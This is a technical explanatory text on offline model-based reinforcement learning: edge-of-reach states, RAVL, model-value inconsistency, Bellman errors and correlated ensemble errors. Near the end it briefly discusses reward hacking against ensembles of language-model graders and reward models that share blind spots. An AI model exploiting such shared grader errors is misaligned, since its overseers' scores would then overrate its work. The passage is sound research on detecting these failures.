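If every dynamics model in an ensemble were perfect, the models would agree everywhere, and a penalty on their disagreement would be zero. In MOPO's theory, this is the ideal case because, by the telescoping lemma, every policy would have the same return in the model as in the real environment, so the best policy in one would also be the best in the other. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this prediction by giving offline agents a perfect dynamics model, and the agents' scores collapsed on most of the datasets.

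### The true-dynamics experiment

The experiment used MOBILE, an offline method from 2023 with some of the best published scores. Like MOPO, it trains its agent on short imagined rollouts from recorded states and subtracts a penalty from the imagined rewards. Its penalty measures how much the value function's training target varies across dynamics models. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned models with the simulator itself and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over six seeds. The last two columns show RAVL, their proposed alternative.

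| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | about 7% lower | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| halfcheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
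| hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE lost at least about 84% of its score on five of the nine datasets. The paper's abstract calls this complete failure, which is too strong for halfcheetah, where two scores barely changed and the third fell by 22%. Halfcheetah may have been less affected because its episodes never end early, while hopper and walker2d episodes end when the robot falls. Sims and colleagues did not test this explanation, but in experiments by Evers and colleagues, pessimism about values also mattered most on tasks that can end early.

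They argue that the result applies to every method with a dynamics penalty, because every penalty is zero under the true dynamics, which leaves the same procedure in each case. This is right for MOPO and MOBILE on these deterministic simulators. In a noisy environment, MOPO's default penalty would not be zero, because even a perfect model would predict a spread of outcomes. MOReL doesn't reduce to the same procedure, because its rollouts are far longer. Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL's HALT state also replaces the value estimate wherever the models disagree too much.

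Another experiment, on walker2d medium-expert, gradually varied the learned model's accuracy by blending its predictions with the simulator's. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though the researchers had tuned its λ over values from 1 to 200.

### States that supply targets but receive no training

The lemma still holds, but MOPO's guarantee also assumes that the agent finds the best policy in the model, and that assumption fails. In practice, engineers cut the model's rollouts after k steps to keep prediction errors from accumulating, so the agent relies on a value function to estimate the rewards after that.

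Imagine five rooms in a row, A to E. The recorded data contain only rooms A and B, so every rollout starts in one of these. The agent can move one room per step, and k is 2. The rollouts that get farthest to the right are

A → B → C

B → C → D

One rollout ends in room C, but the other passes through it, so the agent tries actions in C and learns what they earn. Every rollout that reaches room D ends there. The agent uses D's value in the training target for C but never acts in D, so nothing corrects D's value, which is whatever the network happens to output. More rollouts would not help, because none of them could reach D with a step left to act.

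Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach. For a policy π, let ρₜ(s; π) be the probability density of being in state s after t steps of a rollout. With a deterministic dynamics model, a state s is edge-of-reach if

ρₖ(s; π) > 0 for at least one policy π, and

ρₜ(s; π) = 0 for every policy π and every t < k

The definition depends on the dynamics, the rollout length and the starting states, which here are the states in the dataset. (The paper's formula omits t = 0, but the agent also trains on actions taken in the starting states, and the states being defined are labeled in the paper's diagram as unreachable in fewer than k steps.) When the dynamics are random, almost any state may have a tiny chance of being reached early, so the second condition instead requires the state's density at those early steps to be below a small threshold.

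If the value of the last state in a k-step rollout is wrong by e, it adds an error of at most γᵏ⁻ᵗe to the training target at step t. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, up to 95% of the error reaches the starting state's target. This bound applies to both underestimates and overestimates, and it doesn't by itself explain why values would keep growing.

The growth comes from maximisation and the way neural networks generalise. The policy learns to pick actions with high estimated values, so in room D it will pick the action that the network overrates most. Because the same weights produce the values for all the rooms, D's value tends to rise when C's does. Suppose the network always rates the best-looking action in D 5% higher than C, and every step earns a reward of 1. Each round of training then multiplies C's estimated value by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and adds 1. Starting from C's true value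 of 100, the estimate passes 10 billion after about 470 rounds. If the agent could act in D even occasionally, the rewards it found there would pull the estimate back down.

Offline methods without a dynamics model have a similar problem, because the policy's next action a′ may be missing from the data. The next state s′ nearly always appears in training, since recorded data usually consist of whole episodes. Imagined rollouts solve the problem with a′ because the current policy chooses the actions, but when they are cut short, the last s′ may never appear in training.

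### Evidence for this explanation

Sims and colleagues first checked whether over-optimistic reward predictions could cause the collapse. They trained agents in learned models without any penalty. On walker2d medium-expert, the value estimates passed 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, the agent would need rewards of about 10⁸ per step to justify such values. The model's rewards were below 10 on all three datasets they checked, and no higher than the true ones:

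| Dataset | Reward per step in the model | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| hopper mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The explosion therefore came from the value estimates, not the predicted rewards. The true-dynamics experiment also rules out a contribution from errors in the predicted states, which could have taken rollouts to places where the value function had no training. In that experiment the predicted states were exact, and most scores still collapsed.

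Neither result shows that edge-of-reach states are the cause, since bootstrapped values can grow out of control for other reasons. A more direct test used a simple environment in which an agent moves around a plane, with each action added to its position. Rollouts start in a small square and last 10 steps, although a full episode lasts 30. The edge-of-reach states form a border around the area that the agent can reach in nine steps.

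The agent improved for about 25 training epochs. Between epochs 25 and 160, its policy began to steer it toward places it had not yet visited, where nothing had corrected the value estimates. After that, rollouts reached the border, the value estimates grew without limit and performance collapsed. The final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary point on the border, regardless of the rewards. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced the value estimates with correct ones at edge-of-reach states only. This changed the values of just 0.4% of the states that came up in training, and the agent learned successfully.

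This is strong evidence about the cause in the simple environment. The evidence is less direct for the robot tasks, where the same correction is impractical because no one knows the correct values in advance.

### RAVL: pessimism about values

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) drops the dynamics penalty and trains its value functions towards a shared minimum, as SAC-N does. It also uses EDAC's term for keeping the value functions different. It used 10 value functions on eleven of the twelve datasets and 30 on the other.

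The training data determines what the minimum penalises. EDAC learns from recorded transitions, so its value functions disagree most about actions that differ from the recorded behaviour. RAVL learns mainly or partly from imagined rollouts, in which the policy has tried its own actions, so its value functions should disagree mostly about states that appear only at the end of a rollout. A RAVL agent can then depart further from the recorded behaviour than an EDAC agent can.

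In the simple environment, the variance of the value functions was much higher at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the agent with corrected values. Disagreement between value functions therefore gave a warning that disagreement between dynamics models could not, because the dynamics were exact. But the researchers did not identify the edge-of-reach states in the robot tasks, so they could not check whether the value functions also disagreed more at those states.

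On the robot tasks with true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets in the first table, compared with 93.8 with learned dynamics. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight on EDAC's term when they switched to the true dynamics, and on walker2d medium-expert it rose from 1 to 200. MOBILE had no comparable setting to tune, because its penalty is zero under the true dynamics. Sims and colleagues also report that RAVL's scores changed little when the weight on EDAC's term varied a hundredfold. However, they tested this on two datasets for halfcheetah, the robot on which the original problem hardly appears, and one of the two scores fell from 74.9 to 61.7.

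With learned dynamics, RAVL averaged 77.3 over all twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 76.0 for EDAC and 70.3 for MOPO. These datasets are newer versions of the ones used for the 2020 results, which partly explains MOPO's higher score. RAVL nearly matches MOBILE, the best method with a dynamics penalty, without using such a penalty, but it scores only slightly higher than EDAC, which has no dynamics model.

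Increasing the ensemble from 2 to 100 value functions added only about 1% to the training time, because the hardware computes them in parallel. But Ghasemipour and colleagues reported a ninefold slowdown with 64 networks, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the implementation.

### Did the earlier penalties work for a different reason?

Sims and colleagues conclude that MOPO and similar methods work largely by accident. The penalties in these methods are meant to keep the agent away from model errors. They also keep it away from edge-of-reach states, because those states tend to lie far from the data, where the models disagree more.

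As evidence, they compared MOPO's penalty with the variance of RAVL's value functions. The Pearson correlation was 0.49 on hopper mixed, 0.43 on walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah medium. These correlations are modest. Even on hopper, a linear fit between the two quantities would explain only 24% of the variance. The correlations also don't show which signal makes the agent succeed, because any two signals that rise with distance from the data would correlate to some degree.

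A more decisive test would use the true dynamics for the rollouts but keep the penalty from a learned ensemble. If the penalty restored the scores when there were no model errors to guard against, it would have to work in some other way. None of the setups the paper lists combines the true dynamics with this penalty.

RAVL's results support the conclusion better, because they show that an agent can do well on this benchmark without a dynamics penalty. But value functions may also disagree about states that a faulty model wrongly predicts, so RAVL could be protecting the agent from model errors as well. The two explanations are hard to separate because RAVL and a dynamics penalty may each guard against both value errors and model errors.

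MOReL provides evidence that model errors also matter. Without its detector, the hopper policy earned much less in the simulator than in the learned model. An untrained value function cannot explain this gap, because both figures are returns rather than value estimates. In tests on images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on dynamics disagreement alongside the value ensemble because it worked better than no penalty. The combination averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the penalty alone, and results varied widely between seeds. They say that models for the main benchmarks are very accurate, but that in other settings dynamics errors and edge-of-reach states could cause problems together.

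There seems to be no published repeat of the true-dynamics experiment. The closest independent support comes from Ni and colleagues, who found the same kind of overestimation with learned models. NEUBAY's threshold for ending a rollout is normally the highest disagreement in the dataset. They lowered it so that rollouts stopped sooner:

| Threshold, as a percentile of disagreement in the dataset | Average score on 12 D4RL datasets |
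|---|---|
| 100 | 80.1 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 |
| 99 | 45.1 |
| 90 | 22.5 |

A lower threshold confines rollouts to states where the models agree more and should make smaller errors, so the scores should have improved if model errors were the only problem. But at the 90th percentile the agent scored 5 or less on 16 datasets across all the benchmarks, and in these failures its value estimates were far above the returns it earned. This supports the view that short rollouts are themselves harmful when nothing makes the agent pessimistic.

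When Ni and colleagues added a dynamics penalty to NEUBAY and kept the long rollouts, the average score did not improve, but the score on hopper medium rose from 54.2 to 105.8. These results therefore don't show that dynamics penalties only make up for short rollouts.

### When the problem should not arise

Edge-of-reach states cause harm only if the agent's rollouts reach them. If the dataset covers every state the agent can reach, every possible last state of a rollout is also a starting state, so the agent trains on it. Sims and colleagues found some sign of this in the image tests, where RAVL helped more with medium and medium-expert data than with the more varied random and mixed data. The true-dynamics results fit less well. The varied data seem to have reduced the drop in performance on hopper, but on walker2d the mixed dataset did as badly as the others.

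States where the episode ends are also safe, because their targets contain no further value estimate. A planner that adds up predicted rewards without using a value function is safe too. An agent that learns online should be less exposed, since it can visit an overrated state in the real environment and then start a new rollout from it. The paper leaves the online case to future work.

Longer rollouts help because they make more states reachable before the last step and reduce the weight of the value estimate at the end. This limits the practical meaning of the true-dynamics experiment, because an engineer who knew that a model was perfect would have no reason to stop rollouts after a few steps. In offline learning, however, the engineer doesn't know how accurate the model is away from the data, so a rollout length and penalty chosen for a poor model could fail after someone improves the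 model. Sims and colleagues emphasise this danger.

Some recent work uses longer rollouts even for images, where earlier offline methods typically stopped after five steps. *MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026) uses a dynamics model that predicts the result of several actions at once, so it needs fewer predictions to look equally far ahead. Its rollouts cover more than 100 environment steps. On five groups of visual tasks, MAC-v2 succeeded 46% to 95% of the time, while two older methods with five-step rollouts never exceeded 4%. The agents differ in many ways besides rollout length, and MAC-v2 is conservative in its own way, since it chooses only among actions proposed by a policy that imitates the data.

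## Can conflict between a model and its own value function serve as a warning?

In the true-dynamics experiment, the dynamics model was exact but the value estimates became badly wrong. An agent in that position can compare the value function's estimate for a state with a rollout from that state. This takes less compute than training an ensemble of dynamics models or value functions.

### The implicit value ensemble

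Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, turn this comparison into a measure of uncertainty. From a state s₀, the agent rolls the model forward k steps under its own policy, adds up the predicted rewards and lets the value function account for the rest:

v₀ = V(s₀)

vₖ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Repeating this for every k from 0 to n gives n + 1 estimates of the same quantity, which Filos and colleagues call an implicit value ensemble. The standard deviation of these estimates is the model-value inconsistency. A single n-step rollout is enough for all the estimates, because the shorter ones reuse its first steps.

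Suppose γ is 0.9, the model predicts a reward of 1 at each of two steps, and the value function assigns values of 10, 8 and 20 to the three successive states.

| Steps in the model | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 8 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 20 | 18.1 |

The mean is 12.1 and the standard deviation is about 4.3. A cautious agent that subtracts one standard deviation scores the state at 7.8, and an exploring agent that adds one scores it at 16.4. Most of the conflict is at s₁, which the value function rates at 8, while one more step in the model gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The same spread could result from a value that is too low at s₁, a value that is too high at s₂, or a model that predicted the wrong reward or next state.

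These estimates share all their weights but still differ because each combines the weights differently. v₀ uses only the value function, and the model contributes more as k grows. In a one-dimensional example, Filos and colleagues trained all eleven estimates from v₀ to v₁₀ to match the known values of ten states. The spread fell to zero at and near those states, but not farther away.

### What a gap proves

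A gap between the estimates proves that the model or the value function is wrong, but only under two conditions.

First, each estimate must be an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 20 with equal probability and there is no immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, the correct value is 9, but a single sampled rollout gives 0 or 18, which is off by 9 because of aleatoric uncertainty alone. Filos and colleagues reduce this problem by using models that predict expected rewards and values for a given sequence of actions. The policy still chooses actions randomly, but in their tests, averaging over 100 action sequences instead of using one made little difference.

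The second condition is that the rollout must follow the policy that the value function describes. A planner that searches for better actions may find a sequence worth more than V(s₀), and the difference may be a real improvement over the policy. To score a particular action, Filos and colleagues therefore take that action first and let the policy choose the rest.

### Consistent but wrong

A lack of conflict does not show that the value estimate is accurate, because a model and its value function can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a robot is stuck in a dead end where it earns nothing, but its model predicts a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the value function rates the dead end at 10, the direct estimate is v₀ = 10, and the estimate after one model step is v₁ = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Estimates using more model steps also equal 10, so the spread is zero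 even though every estimate is too high by 10.

Every dynamics model has a value function that is completely consistent with it: the return the policy would earn if the model were correct. Once the learned value function matches this one, the implicit ensemble cannot detect any remaining difference from the real value. By the telescoping lemma, that difference comes from the model's wrong transitions, and from its wrong rewards if it predicts those too.

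An exact model does not remove the difficulty, because errors in the value function can cancel. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, study the Bellman error, which is the difference between a value estimate and its one-step target under the real dynamics. If Δ is the error of the value function, then

Bellman error at (s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ × (average of Δ(s′, a′))

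With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. A value function that is off by 1 at every state and action, with random sign, also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1. At this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can mean an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Longer rollouts increase the disagreement only slowly when the value function's error is the same in every state. If the value function is 100 too high everywhere and the model is exact, the implicit ensemble's estimates for zero to five steps are too high by 100, 99, 98.0, 97.0, 96.1 and 95.1. Their standard deviation is about 1.7, so an agent that subtracted ten standard deviations would remove only about 17 of the 100. An error that varies from state to state is easier to detect, as in the earlier example.

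When data are missing, a value function can also be wrong and still fit every recorded transition. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, s₀ and s₁, where every reward is zero and so every true value is zero. The only recorded transition leads from s₀ to s₁. With γ = 0.9, a value function that rates s₀ at 9 and s₁ at 10 fits this transition exactly, as does one that rates them at 900 and 1,000. No recorded transition starts from s₁, so nothing in the data contradicts these values. An agent with a dynamics model can continue the rollout past s₁, but then it checks the value function against predictions that no data support.

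### Tests of detection

Filos and colleagues first tested the signal in a 5 × 5 grid. They collected 500 steps of random movement and removed every transition into or out of the top-left cell. They then fitted a dynamics model and a value function to the remaining data, each stored as a table with separate entries for every state. The inconsistency was higher at the withheld cell than at visited ones. With longer rollouts it spread to neighbouring cells, and at 20 steps the pattern resembled the disagreement of an explicit ensemble of value functions.

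This is an easy case for the warning signal. Filos and colleagues filled the tables with random numbers before training, and nothing in the data changed the entries for the withheld cell, so its value and predicted reward were unrelated and would hardly ever agree. A neural network instead extends what it has learned to new states, where its value and reward predictions may both be wrong and still agree. The maps also come from a single run, and each has its own scale, so the size of the signal can't be compared between methods.

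Filos and colleagues ran the test with neural networks on five games from Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. They trained Muesli, an agent that learns a dynamics model and a value function from images, for 100 million frames on different numbers of levels. They measured the standard deviation of the estimates for one to five steps on the training levels and on levels the agent had never seen.

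Inconsistency was low on the training levels, regardless of how many there were, and higher on the held-out levels. As the number of training levels grew, inconsistency on the held-out levels fell and the agent's scores there improved. These results are averages over three seeds. An explicit ensemble of five value outputs showed a similar pattern in a single run.

The test compares familiar levels with unfamiliar ones, so it shows that the signal responds to novelty. It does not measure whether the states with the largest spread within a level also have the largest value errors. Lu and colleagues found that these are different questions for dynamics models.

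Filos and colleagues also added fixed random functions to the agent's value and reward predictions so that the predictions would vary more in states the agent had not visited, much as Diaz-Bone and colleagues do with explicit ensembles. Any agent with a model and a value function can compute the inconsistency, but the signal on new levels might be weaker without this addition.

### Caution and exploration

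Filos and colleagues also used the grid to test a cautious policy, which in each state took the action with the smallest spread among its five value estimates. They then made the environment less predictable by replacing the chosen action with a random one 50% of the time instead of 10%. Over 100 seeds, the cautious policy was still less likely than a random one to reach the withheld cell. But the grid has no rewards, so this policy only had to avoid uncertainty, while a useful agent must also complete a task.

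The opposite policy, which took the action with the largest spread, reached the withheld cell more often than a random policy and about as often as one guided by an explicit value ensemble. Both this experiment and a larger one on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that earns up to 1 point per step for walking upright, test exploration. In the Walker experiment, Filos and colleagues replaced every reward below a threshold with zero, so higher thresholds made rewards harder to find. They used Dreamer, the image-based agent, and compared several ways of choosing its actions during training. The table gives average returns over three runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

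| Method | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1,000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Dreamer with planning | 1,000 | 540 | 240 | 40 |
| Implicit ensemble, mean only | 1,000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Implicit ensemble, mean plus spread | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Explicit value ensemble, mean plus spread | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |
| Explicit model ensemble, mean plus spread | 1,000 | 910 | 730 | 210 |

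All the methods except plain Dreamer plan each action with the model, so the gain from using the spread is the difference between the third and fourth rows. That gain is 310 points at a threshold of 0.3 and 120 at 0.5, where the standard errors are 60 and 70. The implicit ensemble did about as well as the explicit value ensemble and required training only one value function. Filos and colleagues tuned the weight on the spread separately for each type of ensemble, and say they did not aim to show that the implicit kind is better.

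Good results in exploration are weak evidence that a signal will work as a safeguard. An exploring agent that overlooks an uncertain state loses some time and may find the state later, and if it visits a state that turns out to be ordinary, it still gains a little data. An offline agent that relies on the same signal cannot recover so easily, because its planner may choose an overrated state with a small spread, even if there is only one.

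Filos and colleagues also found that averaging the estimates can improve an agent's training targets. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, an agent trained on the average scored 22.0, compared with 13.8 for one-step and 4.2 for five-step estimates. Training on the average also worked best on three of the other four games and about equally well on the last. The estimates' errors therefore seem to partly cancel, which they could not do if all the estimates were wrong by the same amount.

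### How training can silence the signal

The comparison is most informative when the model and the value function learn separately from real experience. Muesli trains its reward and value predictions towards targets that contain real rewards. Dreamer trains its value function only on rollouts from its own model. If that training succeeds completely, the value function agrees perfectly with the model in the states that the rollouts visit, so the inconsistency disappears there, however wrong the model is. The robot in the dead end would learn a value of 10 this way.

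Even so, the spread improved Dreamer's exploration on Walker, possibly because the agent was learning online. Its model kept changing as new data arrived, so its value function always lagged slightly behind. An offline agent's value function has time to catch up because the model is fixed. Adding more dynamics models may not restore the warning, since Berger and colleagues found that disagreement in models of Dreamer's type can shrink during a rollout while the error grows.

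*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) trains a model and a value function to agree with each other, whereas Dyna, a classic planning method, adjusts only the values to fit the model. Training both to agree may help an agent learn, but it makes any remaining disagreement a poor warning. If agreement were the only training signal, a model that predicts zero reward everywhere and a value function that is zero everywhere would satisfy it perfectly. Filos and colleagues avoid such solutions by never training on the inconsistency. They use it to decide where to collect data, and the real data then correct whichever part was wrong.

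Fujimoto and colleagues tested what can happen when training rewards consistency. They used two methods to evaluate an expert policy on five simulated robots, with data from a noisier version of that policy. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the values at both ends of each recorded transition until they match. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the later value fixed and adjusts only the earlier one towards the target. The table shows the results for the noisiest data, in which half the actions were completely random. The Bellman errors are mean squared errors, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value.

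| Robot | Bellman error, both ends adjusted | Value error, both ends adjusted | Bellman error, one end adjusted | Value error, one end adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On every robot, the method with far smaller Bellman errors had larger value errors. On humanoid, its Bellman error was nearly 7,000 times smaller than the other method's, but its value error was six times as large. These environments are deterministic, so random outcomes do not explain the result. The result concerns recorded transitions rather than imagined ones, but the mechanism is the same. If training can change both sides of a comparison, the two sides can agree on a wrong value.

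Consistency is more informative when all the value functions come from the same training method. Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between average Bellman error and average value error within each method when they used data from the policy under evaluation. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky et al., 2023) also identifies conditions in which Bellman errors are a good basis for choosing among trained agents, and reports strong results on tasks including Atari games.

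Another approach trains a network to recover a value function that is already known. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) starts with a fixed random function g and computes the rewards, g(s, a) − γg(s′, a′), for which g would be the correct value function. A second network learns from these rewards by bootstrapping on the recorded transitions. This network should recover g where the data determine the value. Where relevant transitions are missing, many functions fit the data equally well and the network may learn a different one, so its squared distance from g serves as the warning.

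The paper tests this on a chain of states, using data that never include one of the actions. Uncertainty was highest early in the chain, where a policy still had many chances to take the missing action. It was low near the end and for policies that rarely took that action. The calculation does not use the agent's real value function, so training that function inside a model would not remove the signal. For the same reason, the signal can show where the data leave values undetermined, but not whether the agent's own estimate is wrong.

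### MOBILE's spread of targets

MOBILE, the method whose scores collapsed under the true dynamics, also combines a model with a value function, but it compares several dynamics models over a single step. For a state s and action a, each model i gives its own bootstrapping target:

yᵢ = r + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) over model i's predicted next states)

The penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation of the targets y₁, y₂ and so on. It weights disagreement about the next state by how much that disagreement affects value. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9. Three models may disagree about the curtain, but if the value function assigns 50 to all three next states, every target is 46 and the penalty is zero. On the staircase, suppose two models predict a safe step worth 50 and the third predicts a fall worth 5. The targets are then 46, 46 and 5.5, with a standard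 deviation of about 19.

*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced MOBILE, argues that the Bellman error is the ideal measure of uncertainty and that penalties based on predicted next states, such as MOPO's, bound it only loosely. It reports that the spread of targets comes significantly closer to the true Bellman error, and that MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL and NeoRL, another offline benchmark.

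The penalty only reflects disagreements that change the value function's estimates. If the value function wrongly rated the fall at 50 as well, all three targets would be 46 and the staircase would carry no penalty, even though the dynamics models still disagreed about the next state. A penalty on disagreement between the predicted states themselves would still catch this case. MOBILE also gives no warning when all the models predict the same wrong next state, or when they all predict the right one but its value is wrong, as at the edge-of-reach states. *CROP* (2023), which proposes conservative reward estimates instead, similarly objects that MOPO assumes predicted variance is a reasonable estimate of model uncertainty, that MOBILE assumes the same of Bellman inconsistency, and that neither assumption always holds.

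### VIPO: using the conflict to train the model

A more recent method uses the conflict to improve the dynamics model. In *VIPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the uncertainty estimates behind most pessimistic methods are heuristic and can be unreliable. They learn one value function directly from the recorded data and estimate another with the dynamics model. They then add the gap between the two to the model's training loss, alongside its ordinary prediction error.

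Suppose two models fit the recorded transitions equally well, but in some state one implies a value of 40 and the other 26, while the value learned from the data is 25. Ordinary training scores both models equally, but VIPO's extra term favours the second. This pushes the model towards accuracy about whatever affects long-term reward, which prediction error alone does not measure.

One of VIPO's value functions learns from real rewards and transitions, so the two are less likely to agree without being accurate than if training could change both freely. But once training has closed the gap between them, the gap is no longer an independent check on the model. The value function learned from the data can also be wrong, particularly where it depends on actions the data do not contain. The extra term then pulls the model towards the same error. If every model in an ensemble were trained against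 that value function, they could all learn the error.

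## When do all the models make the same mistake?

Disagreement among ensemble members does not reveal an error that they all share. Even if their errors are not identical, members that tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same inputs disagree less, and the error of their average grows.

### How correlation hides an error

Suppose K models predict the same quantity, and split the error of model i into three parts:

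error of model i = b + c + uᵢ

Here b is a bias that is the same for every model and every input. The term c varies between inputs but is the same for all the models, and uᵢ is model i's own error. The terms c and uᵢ are independent and have mean zero. If σ² is the variance of c + uᵢ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models, then c has variance ρσ² and uᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

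The predictions differ only through the uᵢ, because b and c raise or lower all of them together. Averaging the predictions shrinks the uᵢ but leaves b and c as they were. Therefore

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)

expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

where disagreement is the sample variance, which has a divisor of K − 1. The table takes square roots of both quantities for σ = 10 and no bias.

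| Correlation ρ | Disagreement | Error of the mean, 5 models | Error of the mean, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.9, the disagreement among five models falls by two thirds, while the error of their average more than doubles. An engineer who assumed the models were independent would divide the disagreement at ρ = 0.9, which is 3.2, by √5 and expect an error of 1.4, about a seventh of the actual error. A shared bias of 20 would raise the error at ρ = 0.9 to about 22 and leave the disagreement unchanged.

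Adding members to an ensemble helps much only if their errors are nearly independent. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, an ensemble of K models is as accurate as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 an ensemble of any size is no more accurate than two independent models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for the accuracy of combined language models.

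Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use nearly the same formulas for ensembles of language models that grade answers. (They divide the variance by K, so their expected disagreement is (K − 1)/K times as large.) They also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal a shared error. If five graders all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 3 and all five overrated it by 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is also the same.

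Finding a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of the truth. For a dynamics model, that measure is the real next state, which is available only for actions that someone has tried. The correlation between the models' errors may also be low on recorded transitions and high in the states that a planner seeks out. Graders of text are harder to check, because the reference is often another fallible grader. When researchers subtract the reference's score from the other graders' scores, the reference's errors look exactly like an error that the other graders share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two references can remove this distortion if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the ensemble.

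### Where shared errors come from

Confounded data can mislead every model in the same way. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) studies records made by people who knew something that the data leave out, such as doctors who could see how ill a patient looked. If a hospital gave drug A to half its patients and drug B to the other half, and 80% recovered on A but 40% on B, any model trained on these records would predict that A is better.

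But perhaps the doctors gave A to everyone who looked mildly ill and B to everyone who looked severely ill, so the records contain no mildly ill patients on B or severely ill patients on A. If B would have cured 90% of the mildly ill, and A only 10% of the severely ill, then giving everyone A would cure 45% and giving everyone B would cure 65%. The records fit either explanation. Adding a million more records like these would reduce the models' disagreement without reducing their error.

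A model may also leave out a variable that the agent could see. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly and 0 for running away. To save computation, the agent's model predicts the reward directly from the sequence of actions, without predicting which bear appears.

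If the agent has hugged 90% of the teddy bears and 10% of the grizzlies it met, then 90% of its recorded hugs went to teddy bears. The model learns that visiting the forest and hugging earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, but hugging whatever appears would really earn 0.25. Staying at home earns 0.6, so the planner goes to the forest by mistake. Rezende and colleagues did not train an ensemble, but any group of models that fit these records without information about the bear would agree on 0.85.

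Models with the same architecture tend to extrapolate in the same way. For example, a motor's speed might rise steadily with the voltage up to 10 volts and then level off, while the data end at 9 volts. Networks that continue straight trends will all predict too high a speed at 12 volts, and they may agree closely. The theory of very wide networks used by Ghasemipour and colleagues gives a reason for this. In that theory, the way a network generalises (the matrix C) depends on the architecture and the data but not on the initial weights, so it is the same for every member of the ensemble.

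Members that share part of a network can differ even less. Such sharing is common in ensembles of reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses to score a language model's output. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common design in which one pretrained language model turns each response into a list of numbers, and each member is a small network that turns this list into a score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten members on one copy of Gemma-2B, a small language model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes, while ten separate models would need about 90. But if the pretrained model turns a correct answer and a plausible wrong one into nearly the same list, all ten members will give them nearly the same score.

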